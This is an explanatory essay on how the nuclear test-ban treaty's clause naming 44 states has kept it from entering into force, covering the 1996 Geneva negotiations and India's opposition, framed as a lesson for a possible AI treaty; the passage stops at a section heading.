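# India, the Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty and the Clause That Names 44 States: Should an AI Treaty Wait for Key Countries?

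## What entry into force means and what the test-ban treaty requires

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. The United Nations General Assembly adopted its text on 10 September 1996, and governments began signing it in New York two weeks later. On 24 September 2026, the thirtieth anniversary of the first signatures, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* described it as a landmark treaty that had yet to go into effect.

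A single provision, Article XIV, has delayed the treaty's entry into force. It makes the treaty binding only when all 44 states named in an annex have ratified it. Thirty-five have. India said before the text was final that it would not join, and eight other named states have not ratified it either.

A provision of this kind is a named-state clause. The case for one is that a test ban means little unless the states able to test accept it, and a treaty on advanced AI might mean little without the United States and China. The risk is that any one of the named states can keep the treaty from binding anybody. Judging that trade-off requires some knowledge of how treaties become binding.

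### From negotiation to entry into force

Governments owe one another nothing under a draft treaty while they negotiate it. Negotiation ends with adoption, which settles the form and content of the text. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, an international organisation usually adopts a treaty by a resolution of one of its representative bodies. A conference convened to adopt a treaty needs a two-thirds vote, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption does not commit any state to join, even those that vote for it. The United Nations Secretariat's *Implementation of the tenth preambular paragraph* (2000) recounts that in September 1996 Pakistan told the General Assembly it was prepared to adopt the test-ban text but could not sign the treaty while it faced a security threat in its own region.

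Signature comes next. When a treaty requires later ratification, as the test ban does in Article XII, a signature expresses a state's willingness to continue the process, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, but does not yet bind the state to the treaty's terms. The signatory must still refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, such as a nuclear test in the case of a test ban. A state that has never signed does not have this duty.

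Ratification is a state's final consent to a treaty. The United Nations handbook on final clauses explains that the interval between signing and ratifying gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. The consent counts from the day the state deposits a formal document with the depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's records. For the test ban, that is the UN Secretary-General. According to the handbook, a treaty legally binds a state upon ratification, but this applies only to a treaty already in force. Before the treaty enters into force, a state that has ratified it cannot hold others to its terms.

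A state can also join a treaty by accession, a single step that does not require an earlier signature. Many treaties allow accession before they enter into force, but Article XIII of the test-ban treaty allows it only afterwards. A named state that never signed must therefore sign and then ratify before its consent can count towards the 44.

South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, defines entry into force as the moment when a treaty becomes legally binding. The treaty then binds only the states that have consented to it. Each treaty sets its own condition for entry into force, called a minimum participation clause. This is usually a minimum number of ratifications, but sometimes a share of some total or a list of states that must ratify. Entry into force can take many years even without a list like the test-ban treaty's 44 states. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*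 (1969), which codifies these rules, took more than ten years to enter into force. Two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union limiting the size of nuclear tests, signed in 1974 and 1976, took effect only in 1990, after hard negotiations over verification.

### The ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Conference on Disarmament

Article I of the United Nations' *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) commits each party not to conduct any nuclear explosion, whether to test a weapon or for any other purpose. Each party must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and must not cause, encourage or take part in anyone else's. Banning explosions for any purpose closes a loophole for civilian blasts, such as those used for excavation. A review conference could reopen that question, but only by consensus. The ban has no end date, though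 a party may withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Because Article I covers only explosions, it leaves states free to own nuclear weapons and to work on them by other means.

Most of the world had already given up nuclear weapons by the time the test-ban talks began. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China are nuclear-weapon states, because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members promise never to make or acquire one, and every member undertakes to pursue disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed outside the treaty and were capable of building weapons. A test ban added little for the non-nuclear members, since they had already promised not to have a device they could test. The states whose behaviour it would change were the five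 nuclear-weapon states and the three outsiders, so any condition for entry into force had to deal with those eight. In 1995 the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members also set a deadline, agreeing that negotiators should finish the test ban no later than 1996.

The negotiators worked in the Conference on Disarmament, a body in Geneva whose members can each block a decision. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), traces this power to the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament, which gave the Conference's predecessor an explicit mandate to work by consensus. Under Rule 18 of its rules of procedure, "The Conference shall conduct its work and adopt its decisions by consensus." An edition from before the test-ban talks has the same wording. The rule covers procedure as well as substance, so one objection can stop the Conference from setting up a committee or sending a finished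 text to New York.

That is slow even when most members want a result. The Conference first set up a committee on a test ban in 1982, but UNODA notes that disagreement over the committee's mandate blocked progress for years. Real negotiations started in January 1994. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the committee in 1996, presented a complete draft on 28 May and a revised one a month later. In August India refused to let the text go forward, so the committee had to report to the Conference without a treaty attached.

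The text survived because its supporters took it to the General Assembly, where no single member has a veto. On 22 August Belgium issued it as a Conference document, and the same day Australia asked the Assembly to take up an identical draft. The Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. According to the United Nations Secretariat, Australia stressed that the circumstances were exceptional and should set no precedent. The move got around India's objection to adopting the treaty, but it left Article XIV in the text. That article gave India and 43 other states a second veto, this time over entry into force.

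### Article XIV, paragraph by paragraph

Under paragraph 1, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all the states listed in Annex 2 have deposited their ratifications, "but in no case earlier than two years after its opening for signature". The earliest possible date was therefore 24 September 1998. To meet it, the last of the 44 would have had to ratify by 28 March 1998. That date is long past, but the 180-day wait still applies. If all nine missing states ratified tomorrow, the ban would become binding about half a year later.

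The treaty can enter into force only after all 44 states listed in Annex 2 have ratified it, so 43 ratifications from that list are not enough. Ratifications by states outside Annex 2 have no effect on the date of entry into force, however many there are. Because the treaty names the required states instead of setting a number, no other country's ratification can substitute for India's or Egypt's.

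Paragraph 2 applies if the treaty is still not in force three years after "the date of the anniversary of its opening for signature". A majority of the states that have ratified may then ask the Secretary-General to convene a conference. The quoted phrase could be read to mean four years after the treaty opened for signature, but states held the first such conference in 1999, three years after it opened. The conference examines how far the condition for entry into force has been met and decides by consensus what measures "consistent with international law" could speed up ratification.

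Paragraph 2 only allows the conference to look for ways to accelerate ratification. It contains no waiver, a provision that would let the states that have ratified set aside the unmet condition and bring the treaty into force without the others. The conference must also decide by consensus, as in Geneva, so a single ratifying state can block even a proposal for more vigorous persuasion.

Under paragraph 3, the process repeats at later anniversaries until the treaty enters into force, unless the conference decides otherwise. UNODA lists thirteen conferences between 1999 and 2023, one every two years. Paragraph 4 invites all signatories to attend as observers. As signatories, the United States and China can therefore attend, but they have no say in the decision. The text does not invite states that have not signed. If a state deposits its ratification or accession after the treaty has entered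 into force, paragraph 5 makes the treaty binding on that state on the thirtieth day after the deposit.

Article XV forbids reservations to any of the treaty's articles or annexes. A reservation is a statement by which a state joins a treaty while excluding some of its terms. A government that dislikes the list in Annex 2 therefore cannot ratify the rest of the treaty and leave the list out.

### How the drafters picked the 44

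The heading of Annex 2 gives a formula, and the names follow from it. A state is on the list if it met three tests:

1. It was a member of the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996.
2. It formally took part in the Conference's 1996 session.
3. It appeared in Table 1 of either of two IAEA publications: *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World*, in the edition of April 1996, or *Nuclear Research Reactors in the World*, in the edition of December 1995.

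The third criterion is a proxy for nuclear capability, since a state with any reactor, even a small one for research, has some trained people and some experience with nuclear material. The formula covered all five nuclear-weapon states and the three capable states outside that group, India, Israel and Pakistan. It did so without calling any of them a nuclear power, a label that would have been awkward for those three in different ways. The next section explains why the negotiators preferred this formula to narrower and looser ones.

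The list is a crude measure of who could build a bomb. It includes Colombia and Zaire, which had research reactors but no nuclear power stations. It leaves out the Czech Republic and Lithuania, which both ran nuclear power stations in 1996, because neither belonged to the Conference. Slovakia, the other half of the former Czechoslovakia, was a member and is on the list. Kenya and Mongolia were also members, but they are not on the list because they had no reactors.

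The list is fixed, which matters more to anyone thinking of copying the clause. Article XIV refers to the states listed in Annex 2, and the formula above the names refers to one day in June 1996 and to specific editions of two reference books, so new editions don't change the list. Belarus and the United Arab Emirates have since opened nuclear power stations, but the treaty could enter into force without either of them. A listed state that shut down its last reactor would still have a veto. When Zaire became the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it kept its place on the list under its new name.

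The drafters provided a way to update Annex 1, which groups the world's states by region for elections to the treaty organisation's Executive Council. The Conference of the States Parties (the future assembly of the treaty's members) can add a state to the list, by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. Article XIV contains no similar procedure for Annex 2.

Formal amendment cannot get around this. Under Article VII of the United Nations treaty text, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of the states parties, and a single vote against defeats it. Timing is a more basic obstacle, because an amendment conference normally follows a regular session of the Conference of the States Parties, which first meets after the treaty has entered into force. The list therefore cannot be amended until all 44 states have ratified, when it is no longer needed. Changing it earlier would need a new agreement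 outside the treaty's own amendment rules.

### The count in 2026

Tonga signed and ratified the treaty on 7 July 2026. The Secretary-General announced the ratification in a depositary notice, the United Nations' *Tonga* (2026). The CTBTO, the treaty organisation in Vienna, put the new totals at 188 signatures and 179 ratifications in *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation* (2026). Tonga is not one of the 44 Annex 2 states, so nine of their ratifications were still missing.

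| Position of the Annex 2 states | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| Ratified | 35 | Africa: Algeria, Democratic Republic of the Congo, South Africa. Americas: Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru. Asia and the Pacific: Australia, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Japan, Republic of Korea, Viet Nam. Europe: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
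| Signed, no ratification in place | 6 | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia, United States |
| Never signed | 3 | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

Russia had ratified the treaty but took the unusual step of revoking its ratification in 2023 (Hiroshima for Global Peace, *Hiroshima Report 2024*, 2024).

The total number of ratifications is a poor guide to how close the treaty is to entering into force. In April 2000 the United Nations Secretariat counted 54 ratifications, 28 of them from Annex 2 states. In the 26 years since, the total has risen by 125, but the number from Annex 2 states, all of which must ratify under Article XIV, has risen by only seven. Of the eight states whose conduct a test ban would most directly change, only France and the United Kingdom have ratifications in place. Six of the nine holdouts have signed and still need to ratify. India, Pakistan and North Korea need to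 do both, and until they sign they do not have a signatory's duty to respect the treaty's purpose.

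## Choosing the condition: the formulas proposed in Geneva

Negotiators settled on the list of 44 states late in the talks, and many of the delegations that accepted it would have preferred a looser condition. Rebecca Johnson followed the talks for Acronym, a non-governmental group, and later wrote their history for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Her account draws on interviews with several of the ambassadors. She also took part in the argument and thinks the clause was a mistake, which may affect how she judges motives.

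Johnson found that delegations gave entry into force little thought until 1996. They expected to settle the clause easily at the end, as they had in the talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 ban on chemical arms. But the clause mattered because, although states could build monitoring stations in advance, the full system for verification and decisions could not start until the treaty was in force, according to Acronym's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996).

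The table lists the main formulas that governments put forward between late 1993 and February 1996, as Johnson records them.

| Sponsor | Condition for entry into force | What happens if a state stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 30 ratifications | Any other state can take its place |
| Australia, Indonesia | 60 ratifications | Any other state can take its place |
| Sweden | 40 ratifications, including the five nuclear-weapon states | Any of the five can block |
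| United Kingdom, France | All members of the Conference on Disarmament | Any member can block |
| Russia | 65 ratifications, including every state with nuclear reactors or nuclear research programmes | Any state with such facilities can block |
| China | All Conference members and every state with nuclear power stations or reactors | Any of them can block |
| United States, first option | 95% of a list of states | The remaining 5% can stay out |
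| United States, second option | A fixed requirement, with a waiver conference after two years | States that have ratified can waive the requirement, if the five are among them |
| Austria | Provisional application as a fallback | States that have ratified can apply the treaty provisionally |
| Iran | 65 of 68 listed states | Any three can stay out |
| Australia, second proposal | All Conference members and observers, about 75 states, with a waiver conference after two years | States that have ratified can waive the requirement |

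### Numbers and lists

Australia led the delegations that wanted the treaty to take effect after a set number of ratifications. It argued that this suited a treaty open to all on equal terms, and that no single government could then block the ban for its own political reasons. Japan proposed a low number because it wanted the ban in force early, so that international and regional pressure could bring in the remaining states.

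A condition that sets only a number of ratifications can be met without the states that matter most. The non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could have provided all 60 ratifications, leaving outside the ban all eight states that were able to test. Sweden's formula partly addressed this by requiring the five nuclear-weapon states to ratify, which the United States also treated as the minimum. Neither government's formula required India, Israel or Pakistan to ratify.

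Britain and France also wanted the condition to cover India, Pakistan and Israel, and at first they tried to do this by requiring every member of the Conference to ratify. Britain's ambassador, Sir Michael Weston, reasoned that since the Conference worked by consensus, it was fair to expect all members to ratify what they had agreed. India and Pakistan already belonged, and Britain and France expected the Conference to admit Israel shortly, along with Iraq and North Korea. But the United States objected to admitting Iraq, the enlargement stalled, and by the end of 1994 both governments had moved towards Russia's formula.

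Russia's formula used the International Atomic Energy Agency's records of which states had nuclear facilities. This included India, Israel and Pakistan without naming them or implying that anyone recognised them as nuclear powers. According to Acronym, the various lists hid an intention that governments found awkward to state. But the agency's list had 68 states, most of which had no prospect of testing a nuclear weapon, and each of them could have stopped the treaty under Russia's formula. The United States objected for that reason.

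A percentage reduces the risk that a single state will block the treaty. Iran's formula of 65 out of 68 states comes to just under 96%, close to the American figure. But a percentage gives every listed state the same weight, so Bangladesh counts as much as India. Critics of Iran's draft pointed out that the three states allowed to stay out could be three of the eight the ban was meant to restrain.

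### Ways round a holdout

The second American option kept a fixed requirement but allowed it to be waived. If the treaty was still not in force two years after it opened for signature, the states that had ratified could meet, waive the unmet part of the requirement, and set up the monitoring system and the treaty organisation without the others. American delegates also saw the waiver conference as a means of pressure, because a government that stayed away would lose influence over the new organisation and a share of its appointments.

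Many delegations liked the idea but not the proviso that all five nuclear-weapon states must ratify first. Mexico called this "multi-hostage taking". It would have given the five a veto over a mechanism meant to get around vetoes, and Japan and Brazil also objected. China, by contrast, complained that the proposal discriminated against the five by singling them out. Some negotiators suspected that China had another motive. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, had said in September 1995 that China would stop testing once a ban had entered into force, so a condition that was hard to meet might have let it go on testing for years. But China announced a moratorium from 30 July 1996.

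Australia proposed two formulas. The first borrowed from the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America and the Caribbean a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Any state that ratified could waive the unmet conditions for itself, and the treaty would then bind that state. Other delegations replied that the Latin American treaty could work with a handful of members because each made its own inspection arrangements with the atomic energy agency. The test ban needed a shared monitoring network, which a few early members could hardly run. Australia suggested that these members rely on national monitoring for the time being. Some non-aligned states thought this defeated the purpose of a multilateral treaty.

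Australia's second version, in a model treaty of February 1996, revived the waiver conference and dropped the requirement that the five nuclear-weapon states ratify first. That removed Mexico's objection but not that of Pakistan, which would not accept a ban that left India free to test. Under the Australian text, a majority of the states that had ratified could bring the treaty into force. A country that had ratified expecting its rival to follow might then have to choose between withdrawing and accepting the ban alone. Acronym also noted that the draft provided for only one waiver conference. If India, say, was still outside the treaty when the conference met, the participants might want to wait, but they would have no second chance to decide.

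Austria proposed provisional application in June 1995 and returned to it early in 1996. Under its proposal, two years after the first state deposited its ratification, all the states that had ratified could meet and vote to apply the treaty, or parts of it, among themselves. They would settle the financing and could start the international monitoring system. The United States objected most strongly. It argued that a provisionally applied treaty would lack full legal force, so members could not deal properly with a suspected violation or inspect a site unless the suspect cooperated. Other delegations asked what would happen to a state that had ratified but then voted against provisional application. Austria's text left unclear whether the majority could bind such a state.

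In January 1996, India proposed a different kind of condition. It wanted the ban to enter into force only after its parties had committed themselves to eliminating all nuclear weapons within ten years. Almost every other delegation opposed linking the ban to disarmament in this way.

### The case for naming states

In his opening policy statement of January 1994, Weston acknowledged that most delegations favoured requiring a set number of states, but argued that a number could not guarantee that "all—or indeed any" of the countries that mattered would join. For Britain, the purpose of the ban was to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so it wanted commitments from states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not already bind. A ban that entered into force without them would not have achieved that purpose. In June 1996 the British government was still telling Parliament that, to be fully effective,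 the treaty needed every nuclear-capable state that no other agreement prevented from testing.

Russia had a similar view of the ban's purpose. India, Israel and Pakistan were unlikely to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty soon, and the test ban offered a way to draw them into some legal obligation on nuclear weapons. Johnson also infers that Russia wanted to be sure China would join and may have doubted that it would without India. China wanted equal standing among the five nuclear-weapon states and did not want India to acquire the same status or become a serious military competitor. Pakistan would not join without India, and Egypt and other Arab states wanted Israel included.

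When governments depend on one another like this, a named-state clause lets each ratify early without being bound until its rival has ratified too. A clause that requires only a certain number of ratifications does not offer that protection, and a waiver can remove it after a government has committed itself.

Britain also had a tactical argument. Weston told Johnson in 2002 that Pakistan had specifically promised his government that it would join if the treaty made India's accession a condition. India would then be alone outside the ban, and Britain thought India would eventually find that position untenable. Pakistan voted for the text in New York but declined to sign it, so the plan failed. Weston said outside the General Assembly that he was very disappointed.

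Pakistan's refusal also weakens the wider argument. The clause protected Pakistan from being bound before India, but it still would not sign. This may be partly because a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose before the treaty takes effect. Pakistan was clearly aware of this. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Issue No. 7, July* (1996) reports that it put on record in August that neither signing nor ratifying could commit a state to the treaty's basic obligations before entry into force.

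Several delegations also suggested letting a state attach a condition to its own ratification, so that the treaty would not bind it until a particular rival had ratified. Pakistan could have waited for India, and Egypt for Israel, while the ban took effect for everyone else. This would have addressed governments' fear of being bound when a rival was not, without giving any state a veto over the rest. It would not have satisfied Britain, which wanted India itself in the treaty, not just reassurance for Pakistan. Nobody turned the suggestion into a formal proposal.

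Opponents of a strict list disagreed with Britain about how reluctant states come to join treaties. Australia, Japan, Canada, Germany and most of the non-aligned members thought that political pressure, backed by a more flexible clause, was more likely to bring India in eventually. Johnson adds that earlier arms control treaties had entered into force without some important states and gained members later. George Perkovich, an American analyst of South Asia's nuclear politics, argued more narrowly in a memo he circulated in early June 1996 that if India was unlikely to sign, requiring its accession was self-defeating, whatever one thought of the ban's purpose. Weston showed why India's membership was desirable, but he had no good answer to this objection, because the clause could secure that membership only if isolation worked on India as London hoped.

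### From eight states to 37, and then to 44

On 4 March 1996 the British delegation stopped disguising which states it had in mind. It floated an informal text that would have required ratification by states on the atomic energy agency's list "not under a legally binding treaty obligation not to manufacture or acquire nuclear weapons". Only eight states fitted: the five nuclear-weapon states, India, Israel and Pakistan. Britain never formally tabled the text, but Pakistan inserted it into the rolling text, the working draft that contained delegations' competing proposals. Other delegations had not foreseen this but were hardly surprised, and generally took it for another tactic in Pakistan's rivalry with India.

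This formula was the most honest, and it drew objections from nearly every side. Japan and South Africa feared that grouping the three with the five would amount to a new definition of a nuclear-weapon state and weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Egypt and other Arab states rejected anything that seemed to legitimise Israel's nuclear status. Israel could accept being one of more than 40 nuclear-capable states, but a list of eight would have undermined its policy of nuclear ambiguity. India said that the formula singled it out, and China agreed that it was discriminatory. Some of the five did not want to share their special standing.

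After that, a short list had little chance. In April, Acronym expected either a plain number backed by political pressure or the atomic energy agency's list, perhaps with a waiver. Johnson recalls that most Conference members expected a list with a waiver. Ramaker, the committee's chairman, listed entry into force among six outstanding issues when he presented an outline of the treaty on 28 March. A 23 May meeting on the subject still produced no favourite.

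Five days later Ramaker issued his first complete draft, with a condition that no government had formally proposed. It required ratification by the 37 states due to host a primary seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory in the International Monitoring System, the planned worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions. Accounts differ on whether Britain or Canada first thought of this condition. The argument for it was that by agreeing to host part of the system, a state has already shown some commitment to the treaty.

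Ramaker chose the formula because he worried that a rejection by any of the five would send the negotiations back to the beginning. Senior Dutch officials told Johnson that Russia and China had refused to accept any chairman's draft as a basis for talks unless it bound all eight states. In a 2001 interview, Ramaker said he had meant the formula as a placeholder. No delegation had a stake in it, and he hoped it would push them all to find something better. At the time, however, he told the Conference that the formula "seems to indicate the way forward".

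Whatever he intended, the placeholder stayed in the draft. Russia's ambassador, Grigori Berdennikov, said he was satisfied with the article and regarded it as final. China and Pakistan quickly endorsed it. Because the draft now contained what the strict camp wanted, its members had no reason to bargain for anything else.

The formula was poor. Mexico objected that it gave a veto to small states that had not even taken part in the negotiations. Scientists had placed the stations to cover the globe well, and they did not want disputes over entry into force to interfere with technical decisions. Two more countries soon added stations, which showed how awkward it was to tie a legal condition to a network that was still changing. India responded to the formula by withdrawing its stations from the system.

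On 20 June Ramaker tried to repair the damage with a working paper that set out a staged procedure:

1. The treaty would enter into force once all the host states had ratified, as in the May draft.
2. If they had not done so within five years, 75 ratifications from any states would be enough. The treaty would then enter into force automatically, five years and 180 days after opening for signature, unless a state that had ratified asked for a conference.
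3. If one did ask, the states that had ratified would meet and could decide by a two-thirds majority to implement the treaty.
4. A state that had ratified but disagreed with that decision could defer its own membership until the original condition was met, or until it changed its mind.

Earlier waivers had required a treaty's supporters to act before it could take effect. Ramaker's plan shifted that burden to the objectors, and its last step protected countries such as Pakistan and Egypt from being bound before their rivals. No other proposal in the negotiation tried to address both the fear of a veto and the fear of being bound alone.

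Britain, Russia, China and Pakistan rejected the plan. Accounts differ on its support elsewhere. Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) reported that nobody else seriously considered it, whereas Johnson's later history records interest from India, the United States, Israel and Japan. Even its sympathisers thought it had come too late. Johnson also faults the plan for its complexity and for keeping the list of host states, which India had already attacked. On 24 June Ramaker presented amendments to his draft that did not include the new procedure, and announced he meant to finish by the 28th.

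Antonio de Icaza of Mexico, who was moderating the talks on entry into force, called a last meeting on the evening of 26 June. He favoured a list with a waiver. After an angry exchange between the British and Indian ambassadors, hardly anyone would discuss the staged plan, and de Icaza seems to have taken the silence for lack of support. He went back to the May text and asked each delegation whether it could accept that version. By Johnson's account, the delegates understood him to be asking whether they had instructions to oppose it. Only India objected, though most delegations disliked the text and several said they would have preferred something more flexible.

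Ramaker still had to replace the list of host states. Several delegations suggested using the members of the newly enlarged Conference, together with a waiver. The United States reportedly thought 60 states too many, and Britain, Russia and China rejected any waiver. On 28 June Ramaker proposed combining two of the oldest ideas in the negotiation, Britain and France's idea of using Conference membership and Russia's reactor list. His formula required ratification only by the 44 states that appeared on both lists. The new list was shorter than either of its sources but long enough to avoid the offence that a list of eight had caused. It also included all eight of those states, as Britain, Russia and China had insisted throughout.

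The requirement that a listed state must have taken part in the 1996 session was meant to exclude Yugoslavia, which the Conference had barred from participating, and Iraq. The United States did not want Saddam Hussein to be able to extract concessions by threatening not to ratify. Yet the drafters kept India, which had announced eight days earlier that it could not subscribe to the draft as it stood.

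Instead of a waiver, Ramaker used a Canadian idea for a political conference that would meet after three years to look for ways to speed up ratification. India worried that the "measures" the conference could decide on might include sanctions. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on a Nuclear Test Ban* (1996) records Ramaker's assurance that the article did not refer to Security Council enforcement measures and left every state free to decide whether to join. These assurances made the conference easier to accept, but they also made clear that it would be weak.

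Attempts to loosen the entry-into-force article continued after the text was out. On 8 August India, by then threatening to block the draft, proposed that ratification by any 65 states should be enough. The United States had decided in July to defend the June text because it feared that reopening any of it would unravel the whole treaty. It nevertheless agreed to reopen the rules on inspections when China insisted, and the final draft required 30 votes on the 51-member Executive Council to approve an inspection. There was no similar effort over entry into force. In the committee's report, Mexico called the article the treaty's most serious shortcoming because it gave states that had ratified no way to bring the ban into force for themselves. Forty other delegations, including Britain, Russia and China, supported the text but said that none of them was fully satisfied with it.

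### Would Russia, China and Britain have walked away?

Johnson asks whether the strict clause was necessary to get a treaty or was only an opening demand that nobody negotiated down. The answer may differ for each of the three governments.

The evidence of a bluff is strongest for Britain. It tested at the American site in Nevada, which an American moratorium had closed to it since 1992, so it would have gained little by staying out of the treaty. Johnson found no serious threat to British security if India, Israel or Pakistan joined late. London did eventually shift. During the Group of Seven summit in Lyon, which opened on 27 June, Weston received a telephone call instructing him to show more flexibility. Johnson understands that this followed discussions between President Clinton and Prime Minister John Major. Pressure at that level could evidently move Britain, although "more flexibility"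 might have meant much less than accepting a waiver. If the call had come in May, it could have changed the first draft.

China's position is harder to judge. Sha told Johnson in 2000 that binding the three had been a very important objective, but he did not call it a condition for joining. He did use that description for on-site inspections and for China's wish to allow nuclear explosions for civilian purposes. China made significant concessions on both of those, which suggests that it could have made one on entry into force. However, American officials took its position on entry into force seriously at the time. They were also bargaining with China over inspections, and even tried to use entry into force as a bargaining chip, so they had their own reasons not to test how firm China's position was.

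Accounts of whether Russia would have compromised conflict directly. Berdennikov maintained in 2001 that his government could not have done so. In 2002, a former State Department official told Johnson about a memo that Moscow had sent to Washington at the height of the deadlock. Russia reportedly proposed that if the Conference could not finish by September 1996, the five nuclear-weapon states should conclude the treaty among themselves, sign it and then open it to others. Washington wanted a multilateral treaty and did not pursue the idea. If the story is true, Russia was prepared to join a ban that did not wait for India, Israel or Pakistan. Johnson thinks that Ramaker might have risked a more flexible clause in May if he had known this.

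The memo is weak evidence for that conclusion. It is reportedly classified, and Johnson had one informant for it. Berdennikov remembered hearing "something" of the kind, but he had not seen the memo and appeared to doubt that it was authentic. Ramaker knew nothing about it. Even a genuine memo would show only what Russia would accept if the Geneva talks failed. A government can prefer a five-power treaty to no treaty and still hold out for a strict clause while it has a good chance of getting one.

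The rejection of Ramaker's staged plan does not settle the matter either. By 20 June the strict clause was already in the draft, so Britain, Russia and China could reject the alternative without having to choose between a flexible clause and no treaty. The real test would have been to put something like the staged plan into the draft of 28 May, where Johnson believes it might have succeeded. But the Conference worked by consensus, so any of the three could have blocked that draft, and Ramaker would have had little time to recover before the General Assembly's September deadline.

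## How India reacted to being named

India had been calling for a test ban since 1954, but by the time the list of 44 states appeared, it had already announced that it would not sign this one. The British government expected India to give way once it stood alone outside the ban. Instead, being named in the clause led India to try to stop the text altogether. By its own account, it had until then been ready to stay outside and let others go ahead.

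### From Nehru's appeal to the talks of 1994

On 1 March 1954 an American thermonuclear test exposed a Japanese trawler to radiation. A month later India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on nuclear testing in a speech to parliament. In *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, Mistry (1998) dates the international appeals for a ban from that speech. His study, funded by the US Department of Energy, follows India's official statements on the subject from Nehru's time to 1998.

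India kept up the campaign for decades. In 1957 it joined Sweden in suggesting a moratorium on tests. Soon after losing a war with China, it signed and ratified the partial ban of 1963, which allowed only underground tests. But in the 1960s and 1970s India wanted an exception for explosions with civilian uses, and it described its own test of May 1974 as one of these. It also refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1968 its ambassador told a United Nations committee that the treaty put all the obligations on states without nuclear weapons.

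India supported the test-ban talks when they opened in January 1994. It had joined the United States and more than a hundred other countries in sponsoring the General Assembly resolution that called for a treaty. Its delegates wanted a permanent ban on all nuclear explosions. They described nuclear disarmament as important but did not make it a condition.

In September 1994 India told the Conference on Disarmament that requiring only the five nuclear-weapon states to ratify the treaty before it entered into force would be too little, and that waiting for every member of an enlarged Conference would cause needless delay. It said that certain other countries that were "key to the success" of the ban had to be in it from the start. India did not say which countries it meant, but any such list would have included India, and Mistry concludes that it expected to join. His inference is reasonable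 but not certain, because the wording India proposed, ratification by a "reasonable and representative group of countries", was a stock phrase in disarmament diplomacy and did not commit any country. Still, the statement shows that in 1994 India did not object in principle to making the treaty wait for important states.

### A timetable for disarmament

India's position hardened after May 1995, when the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. Many non-nuclear members had wanted a firmer promise of disarmament in return. They got principles that set a deadline for the test ban and called for "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons, but gave no date for eliminating them. Indian officials and analysts had expected a shorter extension and, according to Mistry, were shocked at how easily the treaty's supporters won. Within days China held a nuclear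 test, and France later announced new tests.

India saw the test ban as its next chance to get a commitment from the five nuclear powers. An unnamed official told Outlook India early in 1996 that "we have already lost the opportunity of pinning them down" through the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The magazine also quoted a senior official who asked what the government could tell legislators if it signed without such a commitment.

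From June 1995 India also proposed widening the ban to include subcritical tests, in which explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Weapon designers can combine these tests with computer simulation to study warheads without exploding one. Although India had asked two years earlier for a treaty that was "effective and verifiable", a ban on laboratory work would be very hard to verify. In January 1996 India told the Conference that limits on verification should not restrict what the treaty prohibited.

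India made its demand for a timetable in the same month. Arundhati Ghose, its ambassador to the Conference, said on 25 January that the indefinite extension had legitimised a few states' possession of nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations' *Disarmament Conference Hears Further Calls for Rapid Conclusion of Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), she argued that this made it even more important to have a legally binding commitment to eliminate the weapons within a specific time. Four days later her delegation submitted three papers, on the treaty's preamble, its review conferences and its entry into force. The third contained the ten-year condition that almost every other delegation opposed.

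India had a serious argument for these demands. The five had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, by Outlook India's count, and India had carried out one. A ban limited to explosions would leave the five with plenty of data and the means to keep refining their weapons, while India could learn little more about its own. John Holum, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, replied that the ban would still stop the five from developing several new kinds of weapon, such as an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. He said that holding one important goal hostage for another was "a sure way to fail at both".

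Egypt and Mexico, two other non-aligned governments, shared India's criticism of the treaty but did not try to stop the text. In the report that the Conference on Disarmament's committee adopted in August, Egypt called the draft "another partial test-ban treaty", and Mexico regretted that states could continue to test nuclear weapons by other means.

It is unclear how firmly India held to the ten years. Ghose said in August that India had wanted a commitment leading to negotiations on eliminating nuclear weapons within a reasonable period, and had not meant to prescribe a specific timetable. Prakash Shah, India's ambassador to the United Nations in New York, went further on 30 August, telling reporters that India had asked only for an undated commitment in the preamble. His account, in the United Nations' *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India* (1996), does not match the January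 paper, which gave a number of years and put it in the clause on entry into force.

Even the softer demand might have failed. In late June thirteen non-aligned states, not including India, asked for stronger disarmament language in the preamble, and Britain, France and the United States rejected their text. According to Johnson's history for UNIDIR, the Western nuclear powers also refused to negotiate further on the preamble unless India committed to signing.

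### The refusal, the stations and the new list

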